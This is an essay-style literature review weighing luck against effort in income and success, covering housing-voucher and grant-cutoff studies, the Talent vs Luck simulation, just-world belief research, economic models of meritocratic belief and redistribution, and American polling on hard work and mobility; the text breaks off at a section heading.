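Between 1994 and 1998, the Moving to Opportunity experiment held a lottery for housing vouchers among 4,604 families in public housing in five American cities. Some won a voucher that they could use only in a low-poverty neighbourhood, some won an ordinary voucher, and the rest won neither. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) traced the children through tax records. Those who were under 13 at the time of the lottery and whose families used the restricted voucher earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than they would have otherwise.

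Because a lottery chose the families, differences in parents' ambition or children's talent can't explain this result. It is strong evidence that circumstances affect income. The 31% gain was only about $3,500 a year, though, because similar children who did not move earned so little. Children who were already teenagers when they moved did no better and perhaps slightly worse, and the parents' own earnings did not rise. Chetty and colleagues think the benefit depends on the number of childhood years spent in the better area.

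Research grants offer another test. Agencies score applications and fund them from the top down until the money runs out, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, compared such applicants for a Dutch grant for young researchers. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the near misses, partly because the near misses applied for less.

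In this case luck changed later effort. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, found a similar loss of persistence among young applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed funding were more likely to disappear from the funding system than those who narrowly won it, but those who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. Some of that could be because weaker scientists left, but the researchers still found an advantage after allowing for this. Persistence seems to have helped those who kept going, though the study can't show what the others would have gained by staying.

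### How "Talent vs Luck" gets its result

People often cite a computer simulation as proof that luck beats talent. In *Talent vs Luck*, Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) gave 1,000 simulated people 10 units of starting capital each and a talent score between 0 and 1. Lucky and unlucky events drifted at random among them over a 40-year career. A lucky event doubled a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky event halved it regardless of talent. In one typical run, the richest person ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, barely above the average of 0.6. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units.

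This result follows from a few assumptions:

- Events multiply capital, so a run of good luck compounds. Eight more doublings than halvings turn 10 units into 2,560.
- Talent varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so two thirds of people score between 0.5 and 0.7.
- Talent only helps people use a lucky event. It can't prevent bad luck or bring more opportunities.

This leaves little room for talent. The average person meets about 1.35 lucky events in a career. Someone with a talent of 0.6 can use 60% of them, and someone with 0.8, two standard deviations above average, can use 80%. The more talented person gets 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.27 more doublings of wealth, which typically makes them about 21% richer (2^0.27 ≈ 1.21). One extra lucky event, if they use it, makes either person 100% richer.

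Pluchino and colleagues define talent broadly enough to include determination and hard work. They advise individuals to meet more people and try more things to run into more lucky events. The advice is sensible, but the simulated people can't follow it because they never move. Talent or effort would matter more if it affected how many opportunities a person met. *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) used a different model, a dice game in which some strategies were better than others. Winners were still luckier than losers, but players with better strategies needed less luck to win.

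Even in the original simulation, the most talented people did better, ending with about 63 units on average, compared with about 33 for people of average talent. They seldom came first mainly because only about 2% of the population has a talent above 0.8. The bell curve that Pluchino and colleagues fitted to the winners of 10,000 runs implies that about 7% of winners were above that level, so highly talented people were about three times as common among winners as in the population.

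Pluchino and colleagues argue that luck must account for the difference between talent, which follows a bell curve, and wealth, which is extremely unequal. But compounding can produce extreme inequality without luck. If ability alone made one person's capital grow by 3% a year and another's by 5%, the second would have more than twice as much after 40 years. Pluchino and colleagues also cite the Music Lab experiment as evidence that a song's success was not correlated with its quality, but Salganik and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found a positive relationship on average.

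### Testing two popular summaries

"Success is mostly luck" is a claim about the share of variation, while "Hard work is what counts" could be about that or about the return to effort. The studies of pay above estimate how one change affects income, but their results can be roughly converted into shares of variation using the spread of incomes from the worked example, where log income had a variance of 0.3025. The table assumes a return of 6% per year of schooling and a standard deviation of 2.6 years, as among the Spanish employees in Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera's data. It also assumes that one graduate in five enters the job market in a recession.

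| Influence | Comparison | Difference in pay | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Two standard deviations (5.2 years) more | 35% higher | About 8% |
| Conscientiousness | Two standard deviations more | 3% higher | Under 0.1% |
| Graduating in a recession | Recession or normal year | 9% lower at first | About 0.5% |

If "Hard work is what counts" means that effort explains most of the differences in income, none of these studies supports it. Schooling and conscientiousness together explain less than a tenth of the variation here, and schooling, which explains more of it than conscientiousness does, is the worse measure of effort. The true share for effort could be a good deal higher, since a short questionnaire is a crude measure of how hard someone works. The slogan is better supported if it means that effort raises a person's income, provided that it doesn't also mean that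 circumstances don't count. The children in Moving to Opportunity gained more from a move than most people would from several extra years at school.

The claim that success is mostly luck is no better supported for ordinary incomes. Graduating in a recession is seriously bad luck, but it explains very little of the variation in income, for the same reason that one good habit explains very little. Many such events together might explain a lot, but nobody has recorded enough of them to estimate their combined effect. Where children grow up could matter more, though whether that is luck depends on whether the word includes family background.

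Across these designs, more effort usually brings a positive return, or at least nothing here suggests that it usually brings a loss. The best evidence for this comes from compulsory schooling, which is the least like effort. Hours worked are the most like effort, but the evidence on them is a correlation among people in demanding jobs. An assistant answering a student can therefore be fairly confident that the return is positive, but not about its size.

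The return to schooling also depends on the setting. A year of school raised pay about four times as much in Ireland as in Norway, and had no measurable effect on British women's pay after 1947. The reasons are less clear. Clark and Nielsen found no significant link between the return and the school-leaving age before a reform, and suspect that any real differences come from what schools taught and how they taught it.

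Chance appears to matter most for extreme success. Small accidents can decide who comes first, as in Frank's contest, and an early lead often brings further advantages. The Dutch grant winners provide direct evidence that such leads grow, but only among scientists. Frank's contest and *Talent vs Luck* are simulations, and Music Lab tested songs. Researchers can't run a labour market eight times, as Music Lab did with its song market, so the conclusion is plausible for very high incomes but rests mainly on models and analogy.

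## Theories of why people believe in a just world and what the belief does

How much effort pays off is uncertain, but many people are sure that hard work is rewarded. Some psychologists and economists think people hold this view partly because of what it does for them. The best-known theory in psychology is about the just-world belief, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Belief in meritocracy is the narrower, factual belief that ability and effort decide who succeeds. Someone can think that talent decides who gets rich and still think, like Rawls, that nobody deserves their talent.

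### Lerner's experiment and its replications

The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people could hardly function if they thought rewards and punishments came at random, because working for anything would seem pointless. To trust that their own efforts will be rewarded, they have to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief. Observers can restore it by helping, but if they can't help, they may decide that the victim is the kind of person who deserves to suffer.

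Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested this on 72 female students at the University of Kentucky. The students watched a young woman on a television monitor as she tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and apparently received painful electric shocks for her mistakes. She was acting, and there were no shocks. Each student then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable, and the researchers subtracted the rating that the student had given herself beforehand. The groups differed in what they believed about the victim:

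| What the students believed | Average rating of the victim, minus self-rating |
|---|---|
| They had voted to give her rewards instead of shocks, and the vote had passed | −5 |
| They were watching an old tape, and she was now fine | −11 |
| The experiment was over | −13 |
| They had voted, but did not know the result | −25 |
| She was about to receive more shocks | −26 |
| She had agreed to the shocks so that the students could get course credit | −34 |

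All 25 students who got a vote chose to stop the shocks. But those who did not know the result rated the victim about as low as those who could not help, which suggests that trying to help isn't enough to restore the belief. Students gave the lowest ratings to the woman who suffered for their benefit. This fits the theory, because her generosity made her suffering even less deserved. Lerner (1980), in *The Third Experiment*, predicted more generally that the greater the injustice, the more strongly helpless observers would reject the victim.

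Each group had only 9 to 14 students. The simplest comparison, between students who expected more shocks and students who thought the experiment was over, was not statistically reliable, though some later accounts present it as the main result. Not everyone turned against the victim. Students whose written comments criticised the experiment rated her −5 on average, while those who praised it rated her −24. People can apparently also respond to an injustice by condemning whoever is responsible for it. *Rejection of Victims* (Deutsch, 1976) used a similar videotape to test a rival explanation, that observers may run a victim down to avoid the thought that they could be next.

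Similar experiments in the 1960s and 1970s mostly agreed with Lerner's, but later ones often did not. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 55 experiments with 5,947 participants and found that people rated victims of greater injustice only 0.15 standard deviations lower on average. If journals had moderately favoured studies that found the effect, the corrected figure would be about 0.04. The eight experiments that showed the victim on closed-circuit television found much larger effects, from 0.5 to 1.7. Older studies tended to use vivid methods like this, so the pooled data can't separate the effect of the method from that of the period. Dawtry and colleagues also ran two new experiments, in which more vivid presentations made people think less of the victim.

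The effect is therefore probably real when people watch someone suffer, but weak or absent when they read a description. Most arguments about poverty are closer to reading a description.

### How a false belief could correct weak willpower

Lerner's experiment suggests that people defend the just-world belief, but not that holding it makes them work harder. In *Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole built an economic model in which the belief makes people work harder and also affects how they vote. They drew partly on interviews with American workers. In one, Maria, a poor cleaner, wondered whether executives did enough to deserve $60,000 a year, then talked herself out of the doubt by supposing that they might have a lot of writing to do.

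In the model, people have weak willpower. Studying and working take effort now but the reward comes much later, so people give the reward too little weight by their own standards and do less than they think best. Overestimating the return to effort can offset this.

In a simplified version, a person either works or doesn't. Working costs 0.5, and the person works if

0.7 × (1 − tax) × perceived return ≥ 0.5

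The 0.7 represents weak willpower, because when deciding, the person gives the reward only 70% of the weight they think it should have. State benefits are the same either way, so they don't affect the choice. Suppose the true return is 0.8. A realist knows this, while a believer thinks it is 1.0.

| Tax | Reward as the realist feels it | Reward as the believer feels it | True long-run reward | Who works |
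|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | Both |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.64 | Only the believer |
| 35% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.52 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Neither |

At a tax of 20%, working brings 0.64 in the long run and costs 0.5, so the realist would be better off working but doesn't. The believer works and gains 0.14. At 50%, the inflated belief changes nothing, and working would not be worthwhile anyway. The belief makes a difference only at taxes between about 11% and 29%.

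The belief can also do harm. If the true return were 0.6, working would bring only 0.48 after a 20% tax, and the believer would work at a loss. In the full model, where people choose how much effort to make, someone with this degree of weak willpower works exactly as much as they think best if they overestimate the return by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). If they overestimate it by more than that, they work too much.

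People in the model can't choose their beliefs directly, but they can try to forget bad news about the return to effort, and parents can keep it from their children. This takes effort, and people may know that they do it. Suppose bad news comes half the time and people forget it half the time. Someone who remembers no bad news, and allows for forgetting, should put the chance that none came at two-thirds (0.5 / 0.75). A person who has forgotten bad news is therefore still more optimistic than the news would justify.

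Beliefs then affect taxes, because believers expect to work hard and move up. They therefore expect to gain less from redistribution, and they worry more that taxes will discourage valuable work. Poor realists want the highest taxes. If 70% of voters are poor, poor realists have a majority only when more than about 71% of people accept the bad news. Otherwise, people who want lower taxes cast the deciding votes.

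Taxes also affect beliefs. Suppose that keeping up the inflated belief brings a loss of 0.05 in the simplified case. The belief is worth keeping up at a tax of 20%, where it brings a gain of 0.14, but not at 50%, where it brings no gain. If people expect low taxes, they keep up the belief and then vote for low taxes. If they expect high taxes, they accept the facts and vote for high taxes. Each outcome sustains itself, and Bénabou and Tirole call the low-tax one "American" and the high-tax one "European".

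Either the Americans or the Europeans in the model can be the ones who are wrong. In another version of the model, the news about effort is good, and Europeans are too pessimistic because they do less to remember it. People work and produce more in the American outcome, but the poor may be worse off because they receive less from the state.

The model predicts that relative mobility is the same in both outcomes, which matched the studies available in 2006 but now looks doubtful. The tax records described earlier suggest that relative mobility is lower in the United States than in Europe, so something outside the model must explain the difference.

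### Learning from experience, and being right

Piketty (1995), in *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics*, explained lasting disagreement about whether effort pays without assuming self-deception. In Piketty's model, people share the same idea of a fair distribution and learn about effort from their own family's incomes, which are ambiguous evidence. If a family always makes the same effort and half its members succeed, they might have had a 40% chance anyway and gained 10 points from effort, or had a 10% chance and gained 40. To find out, they would have to try working much more or much less, perhaps for generations. Few people will do that, so families settle on different views, either of which may be right. Those who think effort matters little work less and vote for more redistribution, while those who think it matters a lot do the opposite.

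This would explain why people's votes depend on their parents' income as well as their own. On average across six countries, in data from between 1949 and 1966, 72% of low-income voters from low-income families voted for left-wing parties, compared with 49% of those from high-income families. Among high-income voters, the figures were 38% and 24%.

The same ambiguity limits the income records described earlier, which show how many poor children rise but not how many more would rise if they worked harder.

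A case from Argentina fits poorly with Piketty's theory. The government gave land titles to some very poor households, and Bénabou and Tirole report that the recipients became more likely to believe that people can succeed on their own. This looks more like motivated belief than careful learning, because a windfall is not evidence that effort pays off. However, owning land may also have made the recipients' efforts more worthwhile.

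Alesina and Angeletos showed in *Fairness and Redistribution* (2005) that Americans who credit effort and Europeans who credit luck could both be right. In their model, voters want to tax away income that comes from luck but let people keep what they earn through talent and effort. The government can't tell the two apart, so it taxes all income, at a higher rate if more of the inequality comes from luck. But high taxes discourage effort, which shrinks the income differences due to talent and effort, so luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining inequality.

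Suppose that without taxes, luck would account for half of the variation in pre-tax income, and talent and effort for the other half. In the model, the variance due to talent and effort is proportional to the square of (1 − tax rate), while the variance due to luck stays the same. Luck's share is therefore 61% in a country with a 20% tax and 80% in a country with a 50% tax. Voters in each country see a good reason in their own economy to keep their tax rate. The pre-tax return to effort is the same in both countries, so someone who judged it from luck's share would wrongly conclude that effort pays less in the high-tax one.

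Di Tella and Dubra (2013), in *Fairness and Redistribution: Comment*, found two problems with the model. Its tax rate might lose a majority vote to another rate, and it can produce two outcomes even without luck. Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013), in *Fairness and Redistribution: Reply*, conceded the voting problem and showed that a different voting system gives the same results. They attributed the two outcomes without luck to a separate mechanism, in which people who expect high taxes earn less, so voters who gain from redistribution take a smaller amount of deserved income from others and have fewer qualms about it.

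People who believe in luck tend to live in countries that spend more on social programmes, but all of the theories predict this correlation, so it can't be used to choose between them. The theories differ on whether people's beliefs are accurate and why people hold them. To choose between the theories, researchers would need to know whether people avoid or forget bad news about whether effort pays off, and whether they do so more when taxes are low.

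### What the belief may cost

In the Bénabou–Tirole model, people who believe more strongly that effort pays also blame the poor more. Suppose 10% of people never try, and 80% of them end up poor. If 60% of everyone else also ends up poor, about 13% of the poor are people who never tried. If effort pays better and only 30% of everyone else ends up poor, that share rises to about 23%, although nobody has become lazier. Believers overestimate how well effort pays, so their estimate of the share will be higher still. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that the poorest fifth of people work similar hours in the United States and Europe, so laziness among the American poor probably doesn't explain why Americans judge the poor more harshly.

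The belief can also lead people to blame themselves. Someone who thinks that effort decides who succeeds, and then fails, has little else to blame. Bénabou and Tirole describe self-blame among victims as common, but their calculation of the belief's benefits leaves out the distress it causes. Others give up the belief instead. One banker's mother had promised him that hard work and loyalty would bring success. After losing his job, he concluded, "Apparently, it doesn't always work that way."

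The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), argues that these attitudes divide societies. Successful people come to think they owe their success to nobody, and they look down on those who have less. People who fall behind feel humiliated as well as poor, and Sandel thinks their resentment has fed populist revolts against educated elites. Making the competition fairer would not solve the problem, because the losers of a perfectly fair contest would have even more reason to blame themselves.

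System justification theory concerns the opposite danger, that people accept arrangements they ought to resist. Jost (2019) recounts in *A quarter century of system justification theory* that it began in 1994 as a way to explain why disadvantaged people sometimes accept negative stereotypes of themselves. The theory holds that people want to see the system they live under as fair, even when that goes against their own interests, because it reduces uncertainty and distress. *The association between system-justifying ideologies and attitudes toward the social market economy* counts meritocratic beliefs among the ideas that serve this purpose and links such ideas to opposition to welfare.

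In its strongest form, the theory predicts that people at the bottom defend the system most, because they have the most to explain away. The evidence for this is poor. *The Role of Income in System Justification* describes several cross-cultural studies in which people who placed themselves higher in society were more likely to think it fair. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *Social identity explanations of system justification*, dispute the need for a separate motive to defend the system. They argue that disadvantaged people may support it because they identify with their country or hope that their own group will rise, and hope alone may explain why a poor person believes in meritocracy.

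### Helping the believer, helping society and being true

People often confuse three claims about the belief that effort pays: that it helps the believer, that it helps society hold together, and that it is true.

Comparing people who believe effort pays off with people who don't can't show whether the belief helps those who hold it. In Piketty's model, some people believe in effort because they have done well, and others reasonably stop believing in it after a run of bad luck. Better evidence would come from changing the beliefs of randomly chosen people, then comparing their effort, income and mental health with other people's for years. The study would need to last long enough for some of them to work hard and fail, since that is when self-blame would appear.

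The claim about society concerns social cohesion, meaning trust, cooperation and acceptance of common institutions. None of the three economic models includes cohesion. Their outcomes are stable only because beliefs and taxes sustain each other, which could happen in a society full of resentment. Researchers could measure how trust and cooperation change when the belief weakens for some outside reason, but they would need separate results for people who have done well and people who have done badly. Evidence that the belief made the two groups trust each other less would support Sandel. Acceptance of institutions is harder to interpret, because a system justification theorist may see poor people's acceptance of an unfair system as part of the problem.

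Neither kind of benefit would show that the belief is true. In the simplified case, the belief helps at a tax of 20% because it is false. Someone who knew the return was 0.8 would not work. Evidence on whether the belief is true comes from studies of what happens when people make more effort. Holding the belief can, however, make it truer. If believers vote for a tax of 20% instead of 50%, the after-tax reward for working rises from 0.40 to 0.64, though this is still less than the 0.80 they expect.

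## Surveys of what people believe about hard work and luck

All of these theories depend on what people believe about effort, which pollsters have asked about for decades. In American polls from November 2025 to June 2026, the share giving the answer more favourable to hard work ranged from a third to two thirds. The pollsters used different samples, but they also asked about different claims.

### What the questions measure

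Pew has long asked people to choose between two statements, that "most people who want to get ahead can make it" if they are willing to work hard, and that "hard work and determination are no guarantee of success for most people". Echelon Insights gave 1,003 likely voters the same choice in June for *Political Tribes 2026* (2026), and 51% chose the first and 46% the second. That 5-point lead was down from 19 points in June 2021, though the 2021 poll covered all registered voters.

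This question comes closest to the claim about the return to effort, but its two statements aren't opposites. In the worked example, effort raised everyone's income, yet a hard worker from a poor background still earned less than average. Someone who knew those figures could reasonably pick either statement. Hardly anything guarantees success, so the 46% must include many people who think hard work helps.

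The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, uses a ten-point scale, and *WVS E040 Map* reproduces its wording. A 1 means "in the long run, hard work usually brings a better life", and a 10 means that success is "more a matter of luck and connections". The low end is about the return to effort, while the high end compares effort with other influences, which is closer to the share of variation in success that effort explains. People who think that effort improves most lives, but that luck and connections do more to decide who succeeds, have to choose a number in between.

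Results from this scale also depend on which answers the analyst counts as belief in hard work. Voxdash's *Hard work or luck bring a better life* gives the distribution of about 64,000 answers from the survey's round in the 1990s. The share that believed in hard work was 24% if only answer 1 counts, 46% if answers 1 to 3 count, and 68% if answers 1 to 5 count. International comparisons are also slow to produce. According to the World Values Survey, its eighth round began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026.

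The word "luck" itself affects how people respond. Gromet, Hartson and Sherman (2015) gave 195 Americans a passage arguing that successful people had benefited greatly either from luck or from help from others (*The politics of luck*). On a seven-point scale, agreement with the luck version averaged 5.1 among liberals and 3.6 among conservatives. Agreement with the help version averaged 5.6 and 5.5. Only 30 participants were conservatives, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that conservatives object to chance more than to outside influences in general. The World Values Survey puts luck and connections in the same answer, so it can't separate the two.

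Other pollsters ask about people's own prospects. *MAGA meritocracy* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports a March poll by the magazine The Argument in which 61% agreed with the statement "If I work hard, I will get ahead in life" and 33.5% disagreed. Of these polls, this one comes closest to the question of the student considering evening classes. The same respondents were gloomy about the economy, and 65% said their income wasn't keeping up with the cost of living, so people can evidently expect to get ahead through hard work even when they think times are bad.

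Surveys that ask about people's prospects without mentioning effort give very different results. According to Axios' *Belief in the American dream hits record low* (2025), only 25% of Americans in a poll by the Wall Street Journal and the research organisation NORC thought they had a good chance of improving their standard of living, the lowest share since 1987. Yet *American Dream Endures as U.S. Approaches 250 Years* (Raynes, 2026) reports that 69% of more than 6,300 adults surveyed by Gallup in early 2026 expected to achieve the American Dream. Gallup let respondents define the Dream themselves. A third associated it with freedom or individual rights and only 18% with success or upward mobility, so many may have been confident about something other than money.

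Only 46% in the Gallup survey agreed that everyone in the country has the opportunity to achieve the American Dream. Of these questions, this one is closest to the claim that children of poor parents can rise, though saying that "everyone" has the opportunity is a stronger claim.

Small changes in wording affect people's answers even when pollsters define the American Dream as getting ahead through hard work. CBS News' *Pew finds nation divided on whether the American Dream is still possible* reports that 53% of 8,709 adults surveyed in 2024 said the Dream was still possible. When NORC asked that year whether it "still holds true", 34% said yes. One success story is enough to show that something is possible, while "holds true" suggests a general rule.

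In April 2026, AP-NORC (2026) asked 2,596 adults whether the American Dream still held true. A third said it did, half said it once had but no longer did, and 15% said it had never been true. A year earlier, Nitzberg (2025) reported 31%, 46% and 23% for the same answers. Headlines about lost faith in hard work therefore combine people who think the economy has changed with people who think the Dream was always false.

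Here are the recent results side by side. They include a question about control over financial success that Pew Research Center asked 10,357 adults in November 2025, and one about satisfaction from Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life* (2026), which analyses Gallup data.

| Statement | Closest claim | Agree | Left and right | Source |
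|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Americans have at least a fair amount of control over their financial success | Return to effort, though effort isn't mentioned | 66% | – | Pew Research Center, November 2025 |
| Hard work will get me ahead | Return to my own effort | 61% | Liberals 49%, conservatives 75% | Yank-Jacobs, March 2026 |
| I am satisfied with the opportunity to get ahead through hard work | Return to effort, and whether it is good enough | 52% | Democrats 24%, Republicans 85% | Brookings, January 2026 |
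| Most people can make it if they will work hard | Return to effort, and whether it is enough to succeed | 51% | – | Echelon Insights, June 2026 |
| Everyone has the opportunity to achieve the American Dream | Children of the poor can rise | 46% | – | Raynes, January to March 2026 |
| The American Dream still holds true | Return to effort now, compared with the past | About a third | Democrats 17%, Republicans 57% | AP-NORC, April 2026 |

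None of these polls covers what explains the differences between people. Pew asked about that in January 2020, in a survey of 12,638 adults described in The Christian Post's *Most Americans don't believe people are rich because they work hard*. 33% said that rich people were rich because they had worked harder than others, while 65% credited greater advantages. Asked about the poor, 71% blamed obstacles and 26% a lack of hard work. The polls are six years apart, but the 33% here doesn't contradict the 61% who expect their own hard work to pay off, because someone can believe that effort improves their own outcome and still think that other things explain most of the differences between people.

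Questions about whether most people earn more than their parents are harder to find in these polls. Gallup asked about having a better life than one's parents' generation, which covers more than income. Pew has asked about the next generation instead. In its 2024 survey of 36 countries, a median of 57% expected children to be worse off financially than their parents. People could expect this while knowing that they earn more than their own parents did.

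### Left, right and who is president

The partisan gap depends partly on who is in power. In March 2026, The Argument's poll found a 26-point gap between liberals and conservatives. Yank-Jacobs compares this with two similar polls from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. One found no major gap and the other found a six-point gap. On Gallup's satisfaction question, Brookings found a 61-point gap in 2026. The next largest was 40 points in 2019, when Donald Trump was also president. The real return to effort is unlikely to have changed so fast, so some people were probably using the question to express their opinion of the government.

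Yank-Jacobs argues that partisan cheerleading can't be the whole explanation, because conservatives were more optimistic than liberals even under Democratic presidents. In 2009, under Barack Obama, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to believe in the American Dream. That points to a lasting ideological difference, but one much smaller than the gap in the latest figures.

Answers also differ by income and age. Pew Research Center's *Lower-income Republicans are twice as likely as upper-income Republicans to say hard* (2020) reports that Republicans split by income over whether hard work guarantees success. In the AP-NORC poll, 46% of people aged 60 or over said the American Dream still held true, compared with 22% of those under 30. Younger people may also put more weight on whom they know. In the Survey Center on American Life's *Generational Split on Success*, 42% of Generation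 Z called social connections the key to success, while 30% chose work ethic.

In Pew's political typology report, *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) sorted the 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about politics and values. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's profiles of two of the groups, *Leftward Progressives* (2026) and *Tuned-Out Middle* (2026). "Unfair" means that a person called the country's economic system not too fair or not at all fair.

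| Group | Economic system is unfair | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 92% | 25% |
| Left-Out Left | 81% | 40% |
| Loyal Liberals | 77% | 15% |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 60% | 41% |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 42% | 56% |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 37% | 26% |
| Unconventional Right | 34% | 29% |
| Faith First Conservatives | 24% | 21% |
| No Apologies Right | 16% | 16% |
| All adults | 51% | 31% |

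Pew built the groups from people's political values, so wide gaps between them on a question like this are partly a product of the method. The more informative result is that views on fairness and control don't always go together. The Tuned-Out Middle are the poorest group, and only 48% of them think Americans have much control over their financial success, compared with 66% of all adults. Yet they are less likely than average to call the system unfair. Loyal Liberals mostly call it unfair, but Kiley and colleagues found them far more likely than Leftward Progressives to think it can offer a path to prosperity.

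Pew comes closest to asking whether successful people deserve what they have when it asks about fairness, but the two questions aren't very similar. A person could think the system is unfair because of inherited wealth and still think a self-made surgeon deserves a high salary.

### Do Americans overestimate mobility?

Guesses about mobility can be checked against a correct answer, unlike most opinions about effort. Two teams checked them in 2015 and reached opposite conclusions.

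Davidai and Gilovich, in *Building a More Mobile America*, divided the income distribution into fifths and asked people how likely Americans were to move between them. People overestimated upward mobility and underestimated downward mobility. Chambers, Swan and Heesacker, in *Perceptions of U.S. Social Mobility Are Divided (and Distorted) Along Ideological Lines*, used thirds and found that people underestimated mobility, liberals most of all. Both teams found that liberals see less mobility than conservatives do.

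Using thirds instead of fifths can by itself turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Suppose someone guesses that about 15% of poor children reach the top, and gives the same answer however the researcher defines "poor" and "top". In the tax records, 7.5% of children from the poorest fifth reach the richest fifth, so the guess is twice the true figure. The share is higher for thirds because the top group is larger. If parents' and children's ranks follow a standard bell-curve pattern with the American slope of 0.34, about 20% of children from the poorest third reach the richest third, so the same guess is too low.

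Swan, Chambers and colleagues tested the effect of question format in *How should we measure Americans' perceptions of socio-economic mobility?* (2017), with 2,167 American online workers. They first reproduced both of the conflicting results. When they then gave each team's question the other's divisions, both results changed significantly. They concluded that neither question was a sound way to judge whether people's views of mobility are accurate. The five-country study by Alesina and colleagues, which found Americans too optimistic and Europeans too pessimistic, also used fifths.

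Some respondents may also have been thinking of absolute mobility. Davidai and Gilovich's participants thought that more people moved up than down. That would be an odd belief about ranks, but it makes sense if incomes are growing. Chambers and colleagues' participants thought that mobility had declined over four decades. The researchers counted this as an error because relative mobility had been roughly stable, but absolute mobility had declined.

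There is good evidence that liberals and conservatives picture mobility differently. Whether Americans as a whole are too optimistic depends on the question, and anyone who says they are should at least state which groups and what kind of mobility the researchers used.

### Just-world belief, well-being and trust

Psychologists measure just-world belief by asking people how much they agree that, for example, people get what they deserve. Many psychologists ask separately about the respondent's own life and about other people's, because the two beliefs correlate with different things. *The World Is More Just for Me than Generally* (Dalbert, 1999) found that believing one's own life is just predicted well-being better than believing the world is just in general. *Two Spheres of Belief in Justice* (Bègue and Bastounis, 2003) found that people who thought the world just to others were more inclined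 to stigmatise the poor and to favour harsh punishment. Beliefs about one's own life had little or no link with those attitudes.

Bègue also reported in 2002 that people with stronger just-world beliefs tended to trust others more. This correlation is consistent with the idea that the belief holds societies together, but it could also arise without any such effect.

Good fortune may lead people to believe that hard work pays off, as in Piketty's model. In the AP-NORC poll, people who said the American Dream still held true were more confident of finding a good job and saving enough for retirement. Good prospects could explain both that confidence and their belief in the American Dream.

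People's finances could also explain both their belief in personal control and their trust in others. The Tuned-Out Middle have little faith in personal control, and 68% of them say that most people can't be trusted, compared with 53% of all adults. But half of them also can't pay all their bills in a typical month, which could lead them to doubt both the economy and other people.

Financial security can create a correlation between believing that effort pays and trusting others, even if the belief has no effect on trust. Suppose half of a population is financially secure. Among the secure, 60% believe that effort pays and 60% trust others. Among the rest, both figures are 30%. Within each half, believers and non-believers are equally likely to trust others. In the whole population, however, 50% of believers trust others and only 41% of non-believers do, because believers are more likely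 to be financially secure.

Researchers can adjust for income, but not for every experience that might affect both trust and belief in the American Dream. Trends over time don't establish whether the belief affects trust either. The share of Americans telling Pew Research Center that most people can be trusted fell from 55% in February 2025 to 46% that November. Belief in the American Dream barely changed in NORC polls, from 34% in 2024 to 31% in 2025 and a third in 2026. Something other than that belief can evidently shift measured trust, though the belief might still have a smaller effect.

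Even if the belief did make individuals more trusting on average, a survey that averages everyone's trust could miss the resentment that Sandel describes.

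## Experiments that change people's beliefs about mobility or effort

Experiments can change what randomly chosen people believe about hard work. This separates the effects of the belief from those of the circumstances that lead people to hold it, which surveys can't do. Such experiments can test Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that bad news about the return to effort makes people work less and want higher taxes. They can also test Sandel's worry about how winners see themselves and the people who lost.

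In several studies, known as information experiments, researchers show a fact to randomly chosen people and then compare their beliefs and views with those of people who did not see it. In other studies, researchers encourage students to think differently about their own abilities, or arrange for some people to win a contest and others to lose.

### Guesses about mobility in five countries

In 2016, Alesina and colleagues surveyed more than 12,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Sweden. They asked respondents to imagine their country as 500 families, divided into five groups of 100, from poorest to richest. A picture showed two ladders with five rungs each, one for the parents' incomes and one for the children's. Respondents wrote down how many of 100 children from the poorest group would end up on each rung as adults.

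These are the average guesses beside the actual rates:

| Country | Stay in poorest fifth: guess | Actual | Reach richest fifth: guess | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.2% | 33.1% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| United Kingdom | 37.8% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| France | 35.3% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| Italy | 33.6% | 27.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| Sweden | 32.0% | 26.7% | 9.2% | 11.1% |

Americans overestimated a poor child's chance of becoming rich by half, but they were almost exactly right about the chance of staying at the bottom. Europeans overestimated the chance of staying at the bottom by five to seven percentage points.

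Americans' guesses about the chance of reaching the top varied widely. They were 3.9 points too high on average, but the average error in either direction was 10.4 points. Since the actual rate was 7.8%, nobody could guess too low by more than 7.8 points, so these two averages imply that at least 40% of the Americans guessed too low. An assistant that assumed an American user was too optimistic would often be wrong. Knowing the user's state would not help much, since Americans were, if anything, more optimistic in states where poor children rise less often.

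Alesina and colleagues also asked some respondents to repeat the exercise for poor children who are very determined and work hard at school and in their jobs. In every country, people thought that hard work greatly reduced a child's chance of staying at the bottom but did little to raise the chance of reaching the top. Left-wing and right-wing respondents agreed about how much hard work helps a child escape poverty, but right-wing respondents thought it did more to help a child reach the top. Polls can't detect this partial agreement if their only question is whether hard work brings success.

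### A pessimistic message and its political effects

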